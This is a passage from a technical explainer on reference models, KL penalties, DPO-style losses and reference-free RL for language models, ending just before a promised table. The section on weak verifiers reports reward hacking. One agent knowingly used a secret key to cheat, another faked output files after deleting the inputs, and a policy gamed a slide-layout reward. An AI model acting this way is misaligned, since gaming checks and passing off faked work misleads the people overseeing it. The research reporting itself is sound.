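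E[A] − β × [ α × KL(π, π_0) + (1 − α) × KL(π, π_t) ]

where A is a response's advantage, π_0 the initial model, π_t the latest policy, and α sets how much of the penalty applies to total drift. He and colleagues argue that as π_0 and π_t move apart, few policies satisfy both PPO's clipping and its KL penalty, and that two weighted penalties allow a trade-off between the two limits.

Adding the two log-ratios turns the penalties into one, with a reference proportional to π_0^α × π_t^(1−α). The best next policy is then

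π_(t+1) ∝ π_0^α × π_t^(1−α) × exp(A/β)

Applying this formula n times with the same reward gives a target of π_0 × exp(c × r/β), with

c = (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

When α is zero, c equals n and total drift has no limit, as with repeated replacement. When α is 0.1, c is 1 after one round and 6.5 after ten, and it never exceeds 10. The final target is the same as for an ordinary frozen reference with weight α × β, but in principle the method reaches it in smaller steps.

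He and colleagues' training algorithm, DAR, samples responses from the latest policy and trains on them as in SFT, with a weight for each response:

weight = (π_0 / π_t)^α × exp(A/β)

With α at 0.1, a response that has become 1,000 times more likely since the start of training has its weight halved. The program caps each weight, and a cap of 20 works best. At β = 0.05, an advantage of just 0.15 standard deviations reaches that cap if the first factor is close to 1, so the algorithm follows the formula only loosely.

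They trained Qwen2-7B using a larger model's judgements as the reward. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 78.8 |
| GRPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 93.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |

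The advantage is large for summaries and almost absent for harmlessness. DAR's gains were smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences. DAR won 54.2% of length-corrected comparisons with the starting model, while the next best method won 52.3%.

Part of DAR's improvement probably comes from the weighted training rather than the two penalties. Adding the second penalty to PPO raised its win rate on helpfulness from 81% to between 88% and 90%, but its results varied more between random seeds than DAR's did. Another reinforcement learning version collapsed during training.

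He and colleagues also report that DAR earns more reward for a given amount of KL. But the KL they plot for DAR is the weighted mixture of the two divergences, most of which measures distance from the latest policy, so the comparison does not show that DAR drifts less from π_0.

In one test, lowering α, the weight on the fixed original model, made responses better and longer. But setting α to zero left the latest policy as the only reference. Responses then became needlessly long, and 8% had no end-of-text token.

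### A base model or a fine-tuned one

Developers also have to choose the first reference model. A base model, which has only had pretraining, may rarely write in the required format. If it uses the format in 1% of responses, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the base model. If an SFT model already uses the format in 90% of responses, the divergence from that model can be as small as 0.1 nats. A penalty towards the base model therefore subtracts more reward for a change that developers want anyway.

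The NVIDIA team kept the penalty for a similar reason, though other recipes had dropped it. They argue that the case for removing it often applies to training that starts from a base model, whereas they started from a model that could already write coherent reasoning. In their tests, a β of 0.0001 slowed the loss of variety in the policy's output compared with no penalty. These tests used only the fine-tuned model, so they don't show that a base model would be better off without a penalty.

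*EMA Policy Gradient* offers some evidence that a weak frozen reference does not prevent large gains. It trained a search agent from a base model with an average accuracy of 5.9%, and the agent reached 31.2% with a frozen copy of that model as its reference. In the paper's experiments, training that adjusted all the weights needed a small penalty to prevent collapse. Ouyang and colleagues tested an SFT policy with a base model as its reference and found that this did not restore lost abilities.

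## The reference model in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only two of the four networks in PPO-based RLHF, the policy and the reference model. It trains on existing preference pairs and needs no separate reward model, because it defines the reward for a response as β times the log of the policy's probability for that response divided by the reference model's.

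### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the closed-form optimum of the penalised objective, π* = π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z(x), which gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

r(x, y) = β × ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute the last term in practice. But the loss that trains a reward model, −ln σ(r_w − r_l), depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term β × ln Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

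loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The quantity inside σ is the margin, the difference between the two implicit rewards.

In the example of Plain, Good and Exploit, π* at β = 1 has log-ratios of −1.09, −0.09 and 3.91, which are the original scores of 0, 1 and 5, each lowered by ln Z = 1.09. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the shift loses no information. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio form can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt. This includes mistaken rewards, so if the comparisons wrongly favour Exploit, DPO optimises towards the same bad policy as PPO would.

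Each update raises ln π(y_w) and lowers ln π(y_l), with a weight of β × σ(−margin), so pairs in the wrong order count most, as in reward-model training. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the trained model could degenerate. The reference model enters the gradient only through the weight, so for any single pair it affects only the size of the update.

The derivation also assumes that the reference model resembles the model that generated the compared responses. When a public dataset comes without the SFT model that generated its responses, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the dataset's preferred responses.

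### What the loss leaves open

Suppose the reference model gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −21, and β is 0.1.

| Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response | Log-ratios | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | −21 | −21 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A | −20 | −22 | 1 and −1 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| B | −24 | −26 | −3 and −5 | 0.2 | 0.598 |

Policies A and B have the same loss, although B gives the preferred response only a twentieth of the probability that the reference model gives it. The probability that B removes from these two responses must go to other responses, which have no terms in the loss.

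PPO samples from the policy during training, so if the policy began to produce some new response often, the reward model would score that response and the penalty would count its log-ratio. DPO draws no samples, so neither would happen. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training. They also report a theorem by Song and colleagues showing that, to reach the best policy, methods that learn from fixed pairs need data covering the responses of every policy they might consider, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's responses. Song and colleagues' hybrid method adds a KL penalty, measured on fresh samples, to the DPO loss.

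*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with anything. Suppose the reference gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 has exactly the same loss as the reference, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two. At β = 0.1, this policy is optimal for a reward that scores the third response 0.44 points above the others, and the data contain no evidence against such a reward. A separate reward model would also have to score the third response without any comparisons, but in DPO that score directly determines how likely the policy is to give the response.

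The researchers also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree. They first fine-tuned it on one path, then trained it on a single comparison in which that path was preferred to another. Training with DPO or either of two related losses made both paths less likely and moved substantial probability to paths outside the comparison.

Some of the fall in the preferred responses' probability is unavoidable in language models. The SFT model used as the reference has usually been trained on these responses, so they are roughly samples from it. Over samples from the reference, the average log-ratio of π to π_ref is −KL(π_ref, π), which is never positive, so moving away from the reference tends to lower the preferred responses' average log-probability. In summarisation experiments, quality first improved as this average fell and declined only later.

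### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Those experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, three losses and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with the human-written ones in the dataset. As divergence from the reference grew, win rates rose and then fell, much as they do with a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula, d × (α − β′ × ln d), fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the data support this rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula.

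With weaker constraints, most runs did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot have caused the decline. For DPO, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had little relation to the win rate, so a developer could not use them to tell when the win rate peaked.

The 1B model drifted much further at a given β than the larger ones, and its performance began to decline almost at once. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models tolerate more optimisation, since in DPO the policy is also the reward model. One feature the models exploited was response length, which the implicit reward followed most closely in the smallest model and under tight KL limits. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not stop over-optimisation.

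The shape of the loss may contribute to over-optimisation. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the ideal margin for a pair with a single label is infinite at every β. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises (margin − 1)², which at β = 0.1 gives a target of 10 nats for the difference between the two log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO generally stayed closer to the reference and was less prone to over-optimisation, with little or no over-optimisation in the 6.9B model. The third loss, SLiC, also stops rewarding increases in the margin once it reaches 1, but it behaved much like DPO. Unlike SLiC, IPO pulls larger margins back down, which may explain its advantage.

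### Adding a χ² term

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty behind DPO is itself too weak. They penalise the χ² divergence as well. If z is the ratio π / π_ref, the reward for which a policy is best becomes

r(x, y) = β × (z + ln z) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels as before, so χPO replaces each ln z in the DPO loss with z + ln z. It also clips very large margins. The KL term is still needed because a pure χ² penalty can make some probabilities exactly zero, where the equation relating reward to policy no longer holds.

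The extra z limits how much more likely a response can become. If rewards span a range R, the optimal ratio is at most about exp(R/β) under KL and about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. The next table applies both penalties to Plain, Good and Exploit. The true value under the reference is 0.28.

| β | Exploit's probability, KL | Exploit's probability, KL + χ² | True value, KL | True value, KL + χ² |
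|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.08 | −0.98 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.16 | −1.00 | 0.48 |

The combined penalty is stronger at the same β, so comparing the two penalties within a row favours it. But the KL policy's true value never exceeds 0.31 at any β. With KL alone, any β small enough to make the policy strongly favour Good makes it favour Exploit even more. The combined penalty fails in the same way only at much smaller β.

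Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a good policy depends on how well the reference covers that policy. For DPO, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. The proof assumes that the compared responses came from the reference model and that annotators' choices follow the σ formula. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for rewards that span 5 points, so the bound is a poor guide to how much data a real project needs. In Laidlaw and colleagues' reinforcement learning tests on language models, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs.

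### How strong the reference should be, and which model to use

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7B models on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 response pairs that GPT-4 had scored. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the better response had the higher probability under the Mistral policy, rather than the higher implicit reward.

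| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Pairs ranked correctly by the Mistral policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 70.4 |

Earlier projects had used a β of 0.1 for both models, which was too strict, but the best value was close to the one at which training failed. At small β, the probabilities of a few tokens changed enormously. The end-of-text token's probability fell the most, so responses grew longer. A log-ratio of −10 means that a token is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. The loss limits only the margin of a whole response, so it does little to prevent such changes in individual tokens.

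At β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72% of the pairs correctly, while the policy ranked only 49.5% correctly. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) explains the gap by splitting the loss. The margin is β times the difference between the policy's preference for the better response and the reference's, which is fixed for each pair. Suppose the reference gives the better response a log-probability of −23 and the worse one −19. If training moves the policy to −22 and −20, the margin is 0.2 and the loss 0.598, as for policies A and B, but the policy still makes the worse response about seven times as likely as the better one.

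Liu and his co-authors also tried stronger models as the reference. Mistral did best with a later instruction-tuned Mistral, scoring 20.25, against 16.25 with its own starting point. Llama 3 70B, though much stronger, gave only 15.37. For Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, Llama 3 raised the best score from 10.46 to 11.17, while the later Mistral lowered it to 7.85. The researchers suggest that the reference has to resemble the policy. The two models don't have to share a vocabulary, because DPO needs only the probability of the whole response. Llama 3, for example, splits text into different tokens from Tulu 2.

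Part of the gain probably came from imitating the reference. When β is large, the policy can reach a low loss only by roughly copying the reference's relative preference between the two responses. With the later Mistral as the reference, a β of 10 already gave 18.74, close to that model's own score of 20.55.

### Removing the reference from the loss

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the reference's offset by arguing that, without it, the loss could reward responses for being likely from the start instead of rewarding what training changed. But the offset makes the loss depend on the reference, while users receive text drawn from the policy alone. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes dropping the reference as a natural response to this mismatch, because the loss then depends on the same probabilities that generate the text.

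The simplest version deletes the two reference terms:

loss = −ln σ( β × ln π(y_w | x) − β × ln π(y_l | x) )

Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. At the best β, Mistral trained with this loss scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its responses were twice as long. It agreed with the annotations more often, ranking 70% of the pairs correctly against 60.5% for DPO, but this did not produce better text. Later methods without a reference model add something to this loss or change how it measures probability.

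**Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO)** adds an SFT term, −ln π(y_w | x), to the loss above. In the earlier example, policy B's loss would then be 4 higher than policy A's, because the preferred response is 4 nats less likely under B. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for translation, where the rejected response is often good but slightly flawed. The paper justifies dropping the reference model with a proof that assumes the reference is already the ideal policy, so the proof does not cover the usual case, where the reference is an SFT model.

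A 13B translation model trained with CPO on 22,000 sentence pairs, with 12 million trainable parameters, matched or outperformed GPT-4. But two of the three automatic metrics in the main comparison were also used to choose the preferred translations for training, so the same errors could have affected both training and testing.

**Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had noticed that SFT on preferred responses alone also made the rejected ones more likely. Let p(y) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and let odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)). The loss is

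loss = −ln p(y_w) − λ × ln σ( ln odds(y_w) − ln odds(y_l) )

If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 for the preferred response and −0.7 for the rejected one, the first term of ORPO's loss is 0.50. With λ at 0.1, the second term is 0.05, so most of the loss is ordinary SFT loss. ORPO can start from a base model and doesn't need an earlier SFT model as a reference. A Mistral 7B model trained this way scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for Zephyr, a well-known DPO model. Liu and colleagues later showed that Zephyr's β of 0.1 was a poor choice. With β at 0.01, DPO scored 16.25, against 14.7 for ORPO in a comparable setting.

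**Simple preference optimisation (SimPO)** has no SFT term. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token, a(y), and require the preferred response to win by a target margin γ:

loss = −ln σ( β × a(y_w) − β × a(y_l) − γ )

Averaging corrects for length, which the reference did indirectly. Longer responses have lower total log-probabilities under any model, and dividing by the reference's probability cancels part of that effect. Without a reference, length can decide the comparison. Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −20 over 20 tokens and the rejected one −22 over 40 tokens. The preferred response has the higher total but the lower average, at −1.0 against −0.55. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is 2.04, so training pushes hard on a pair for which the unaveraged loss would be close to zero.

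Averaging does not fix the weakness in the earlier example, because if both responses have the same length, log-probabilities of −24 and −26 give the same SimPO loss as −20 and −22. Meng and colleagues observed only a modest divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and language models' natural resistance to forgetting. They warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates.

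SimPO had a clear lead in their 2024 comparison. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. "Base" models had only the researchers' own SFT before preference training, and "Instruct" models were existing releases.

| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
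| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 | 19.1 | | |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 | | |

Without averaging, SimPO performed worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. SimPO cut running time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO program, although storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance removes much of that difference.

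### Does dropping the reference cost anything?

Later tests with more even tuning found smaller differences. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (ICML 2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses, starting every method from an SFT model and trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. Starting from an SFT model meant changing ORPO, which originally trained in one stage. The original form scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. When they ran SFT first and then trained on the odds term alone, ORPO scored 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO.

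The next table shows four of the tuned losses. For the summarisation results, GPT-4o compared a 3B model's summaries with those in the dataset. The Arena-Hard results are for an 8B model on a benchmark of difficult technical questions.

| Loss | Reference in the loss | Summary win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Yes | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | No | 91.6 | 21.5 |
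| ORPO, odds term only | No | 90.2 | 20.9 |

The Arena-Hard scores are uncertain by about 2 points either way, so the two losses without a reference did at least as well as the two with one. In Meng and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 Base, SimPO had scored 7.5 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard. Most of that gap disappeared with a different set-up and broader tuning.

Whether the loss compares the two responses with each other mattered more than whether it uses a reference. All four losses in the table make this comparison. Four others, which separately raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, scored between 13.5% and 17.3% on Arena-Hard, even though three of them use a reference. On mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5 models, the choice between log-ratios and odds again made no consistent difference.

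The reference did seem to help when the SFT stage was very short. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied how much of a 208,000-example dataset they used for SFT. With 1% to 5% of it, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. By about 10%, every method had reached at least 95% of its full-data score. They do not explain the early advantage. The reference gives each pair a fixed offset, which may matter more when the starting model still ranks responses badly. But ASFT, which has no reference, also beat ORPO and SimPO at 3%, so the reference cannot explain the whole pattern.

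These comparisons measured the quality of chat, summaries and mathematics after short training with small learning rates, but did not test whether the models lost unrelated abilities. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The experiment had no DPO run for comparison, so it cannot show whether the forgetting came from the lack of a reference model or from the use of fixed data.

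## Reinforcement learning without a reference model

A developer can remove the reference model from reinforcement learning by setting β, the weight of the KL penalty, to zero. Several teams building reasoning models did this in early 2025, and it has since become common in large open-weight projects. The policy still generates new responses during training, and these are still scored, but the objective no longer depends on where the policy started.

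### What setting β to zero changes

Removing the reference model makes the computation slightly simpler. The program no longer runs the reference model on the responses or keeps its weights in memory. In PPO, every token reward except the last becomes zero. In GRPO, the k3 term disappears from the loss, so a group of responses that are all correct or all wrong no longer changes the policy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this by generating extra responses and discarding such groups until the batch is full.

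A bigger change is that many policies can be optimal. With β at zero, J is the average reward. If every correct answer earns 1, every policy that is always correct is optimal, whether it explains its work in clear English or switches between three languages. Even a very small penalty would favour the always-correct policy closest to the reference model. Without a penalty, which of these policies results depends on the path that training takes.

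The penalty also undoes accidental changes. Suppose a noisy update makes the policy begin more of its responses with "Okay", and this has no effect on the reward. The penalty would gradually reverse the change. At β = 0, nothing in the objective reverses it, and later noise can strengthen it.

### What still limits the policy

PPO's clipping stays in place when the reference model is removed. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty can give exactly the same gradient as clipping if each sampled token has its own penalty weight. The weight is a step function that jumps at the edge of the clipping range. However, this penalty is for moving away from the previous round's policy, so it does not replace the reference model. *DAPO* raises the top of the clipping range from 1.2 to 1.28, which gives rare tokens more room to become likely.

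*Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of verifiable rewards that are sometimes wrong, points out that clipping has no effect when the learning rate is small enough, because the probability ratio stays too close to 1 to reach the clipping limit. The learning rate then determines how fast the policy changes.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They used a learning rate of one in a million, as *DAPO* did. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each update, so 500 updates can move a weight by about 0.0005. This limits how far the weights can move from those of the starting model, but small changes to many weights can still change the output a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues found that distance in weights predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

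Training on the policy's own recent responses also tends to keep it near its starting point. Developers can stop training early, too. Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps, tested the model every 100 steps, and kept the version that scored highest on a benchmark separate from the training tasks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

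### The arguments from 2025

Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication of DeepSeek's reasoning training, used PPO with simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty in February 2025, according to *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. A month later, two papers gave different reasons for leaving the penalty out.

*DAPO* argues that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so limiting this movement is unnecessary. This argument is incomplete, because a policy might move far without needing to. A better reason to omit the penalty is that, when it is part of the reward, it adds up over the tokens, while the reward for a correct answer stays the same. Suppose a response has 20,000 tokens, slightly below *DAPO*'s maximum length, and an average log-ratio of only 0.01 nats per token. The total is 200 nats, so at β = 0.005 the penalty is 1, which is half the difference between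 *DAPO*'s rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

GRPO averages its penalty over the tokens, so longer responses do not increase it in the same way. But at each token, the penalty still pushes the policy towards the reference model, which rarely produces such long reasoning.

*DAPO* raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from almost 0% to 50%. DeepSeek had earlier reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many training steps. The *DAPO* team's ordinary GRPO run reached 30%, and the team then added five changes one at a time. The largest gain, 8 points, came when the team discarded groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong. Removing the KL penalty was not one of the five changes, so the results show that training can work well without the penalty, but not how much removing it helped.

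The second argument is that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, has no training data for the policy to move away from (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). If the correct answer is 72, a program can check for 72 just as reliably in strange text as in ordinary text.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" sets β, the weight on the KL penalty, to zero in all its experiments with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that no longer divides by the length of the response or by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A 7B model trained this way reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight GPUs. The paper suggests that removing the penalty may also improve performance, but it can't confirm this because it has no runs with the penalty to compare against.

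### When a verifier checks only part of the task

The argument about rewards holds for what the verifier checks. A matching final answer is good evidence that a model solved a mathematics problem, though faulty reasoning can sometimes reach the right number. For a programming task, the tests may leave much of the request unchecked. A policy can then earn the reward without meeting the unchecked parts of the request, even though the verifier works as written.

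Such gaps can be very common. Ivison and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to check the 14,601 terminal tasks they had generated. The model flagged 76% for having verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 11% for giving away the answer in the agent's starting files. It found no problems in 8%. They then used the same model to repair most of the tasks and dropped the rest. These figures are one model's judgements, and a weak verifier doesn't prove that a policy exploited it. However, an earlier version of the work had trained agents on about 14,600 tasks before these repairs.

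The trained 9B agent sometimes cheated on the separate benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. In a cipher-breaking task, it imported the secret key from the program's internal data. It described this as cheating in its reasoning but submitted the result anyway. In another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts failed the benchmark's tests and scored zero. The researchers found these two cases in a light check, which was not enough to establish how common cheating was or whether training had increased it.

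*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a 744-billion-parameter open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives an example from training. One reward for making presentation slides was based on the measured size and position of elements on the page. The policy learned to cut off text that was too long and to manipulate the spacing, which scored well on these measurements without improving the layout. The developers changed the program that displayed and measured the slides so that these tricks no longer worked.

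Whether a reference model would have prevented this kind of cheating depends on the task, because the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's ratio of cheats to honest solutions when both earn the same reward. If the reference model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and cheats successfully in 0.1%, cheats make up about 5% of the passing responses at the optimum. On a harder task, where it solves the task honestly in only 0.01% of attempts and cheats just as often, they make up 91%. Without a penalty, a policy that always cheats is as good as one that never does. A reference model therefore helps most on tasks that the starting model can already do honestly, which are the tasks that least need further training.

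### Recipes from 2026

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and states that recent large open systems "have converged on omitting this term". *GLM-5* removes the penalty from its reasoning stage to make the policy improve faster. That stage covers mathematics, science, code and tool use. Some of its pass-or-fail rewards come from judge models, so Dr. GRPO's argument about rule-based rewards does not fully apply.

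The Kimi models also learn largely from tasks with tools. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. The method has since grown in scale, and Kimi K3 trained in 51 million small virtual machines, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Kimi (2026) describes K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Lambert lists K3 among the recipes with no penalty for distance from a reference model.

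*Tmax* is one of the few papers to report trying RL both with and without a KL penalty. Many of its runs collapsed after 300 steps. In the June 2026 version, Ivison and colleagues write that a small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but gave lower reward overall than training without one. They left the penalty out and used other methods to stabilise training, including larger groups of 32 responses per prompt. They report no figures for the penalised runs, and they compare training reward. If many of the verifiers were weak, the runs without a penalty could have gained part of their advantage by exploiting them.

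Trained without a penalty, their 9B agent scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 21% for its starting model. In the June version, training also raised scores on two kinds of task it did not target, from 44% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and from 73% to 91% on AIME math problems. Both depend on skills close to those in training, so these gains do not show whether the model kept unrelated abilities.

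Other recipes from 2026 keep the penalty. *CoTrace* (2026) uses Tmax's training program but sets β to 0.01. It alternates between training the model and improving the harness, the software that connects the model to the terminal. Each training stage has a budget of only 2,304 attempts, as many as Tmax uses in nine steps. The penalty limits how much each stage can change the model before work on the harness resumes.

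*BoostAPR* (2026), a method for repairing programs, uses two reward models and a frozen reference model. It adjusts the KL penalty coefficient β to hold the KL divergence near a target of 0.1, so that the policy doesn't move too far from its initial distribution. This fits the argument that the penalty should be dropped only when there is no learned reward.

Some developers keep the reference model even when the reward is verifiable. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) rewards logical reasoning that passes formal verification, but still adds a k3 penalty to the loss, measured against a fixed reference model. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) also keeps a penalty when training agents over many turns. Its method already runs the frozen starting model to calculate token energy, which guides training, so using the same model as the reference adds little computation.

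### Why the sampling policy became the main concern

When training models on long agent tasks, developers worry less about the policy's distance from the starting model than about the difference between the policy they are updating and the one that generated the responses. These two policies can differ even when they have the same weights. Large projects generate text with one program, the inference engine, and calculate updates with another, the training engine. The programs round numbers differently and may perform operations in a different order, so they can give the same token different probabilities.

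Small technical choices can make this mismatch serious. *GLM-5* describes a model whose attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens at each position. Some fast versions of the selection step did not always pick the same tokens from the same input, and performance fell drastically after a few training steps. A slightly slower version that always made the same selection solved the problem. Ivison and colleagues reduced a similar mismatch by computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers.

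Asynchronous training adds a second source of disagreement, because the policy keeps changing while the inference engine generates. An agent may need an hour for one task and a minute for another, and the inference engine may receive new weights partway through a long attempt. The longest attempts are usually the most out of date. *GLM-5*'s program records which versions of the policy produced each response and discards the response if the oldest version is too far behind the current one.

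The mismatch does more damage in tasks with many turns because an agent's early actions affect everything it sees later. Ivison and colleagues' tasks often took more than 20 steps. Training became less stable beyond 10 turns, while pilot runs with fewer than five turns did not have this problem.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that helps explain why length matters. They measure disagreement with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' token probabilities. Let D be the largest such distance in any context. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and responses have T tokens, then

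true gain ≥ estimated gain − 2 × T × (T − 1) × D²

where the program estimates the gain from the sampling policy's responses. With D at 0.001, the last term is 0.02 for a response of 100 tokens. For 1,000 tokens it is 2.0, more than the whole range of the reward, so the result no longer guarantees anything.

A KL penalty towards the starting model does not measure this disagreement. At the first step, the policy and the reference have the same weights, so the penalty is zero, but the two engines may already disagree. The penalty can still help indirectly by slowing changes to the policy, as it did in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs and in Tmax, but it also limits changes that the developer wants.

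### Masking tokens

The usual alternative is to leave out tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. *GLM-5* uses a technique called IcePop in its reasoning stage. It works as follows:

1. The inference engine generates a response and saves the probability of each token it draws.
2. The training engine calculates the probability of the same tokens with the same weights.
3. The program divides the training engine's probability by the inference engine's.
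4. If the result lies between 0.5 and 2, the program multiplies that token's part of the loss by it. Otherwise the token contributes nothing.

Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gives it 0.08. The ratio is 0.8, so the token stays in the loss with a weight of 0.8. If the probabilities are 0.010 and 0.004, the ratio is 0.4 and the program leaves the token out. The upper limit of 2 appears as "β = 2" in the *GLM-5* report, but this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.

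PPO's clipping then applies separately to changes in the policy since the batch began. *GLM-5* combines the two steps for its asynchronous agent training. The program divides each token's probability under the current policy by the probability saved during generation, and leaves out tokens whose ratio falls outside a chosen range. It therefore doesn't need to store every older version of the policy to recalculate those probabilities.

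*Kimi K2.5* (2026) sets its range on the logarithm of the ratio, which also limits the ratio itself. For example, a log-ratio between −0.69 and 0.69 corresponds to a ratio between 0.5 and 2.

Qi and colleagues argue that ratios are a poor measure of disagreement for language models. A rare token's ratio can be huge even though almost no probability has moved, while a very likely token can lose a lot of probability with little change in its ratio. When they compared the two engines with identical weights, the ratios were especially unstable for rare tokens.

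Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), estimates the total variation distance instead. The simplest version treats each position as having only two outcomes, the sampled token or anything else, so the distance is the difference between the two policies' probabilities for the sampled token. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes how DPPO leaves a token out only if this difference exceeds a limit and the update would increase it further.

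The table compares three rules. The first two tokens are Qi and colleagues' examples, and the DPPO limit of 0.1 is the one in Tmax. A positive advantage means the update would raise the token's probability.

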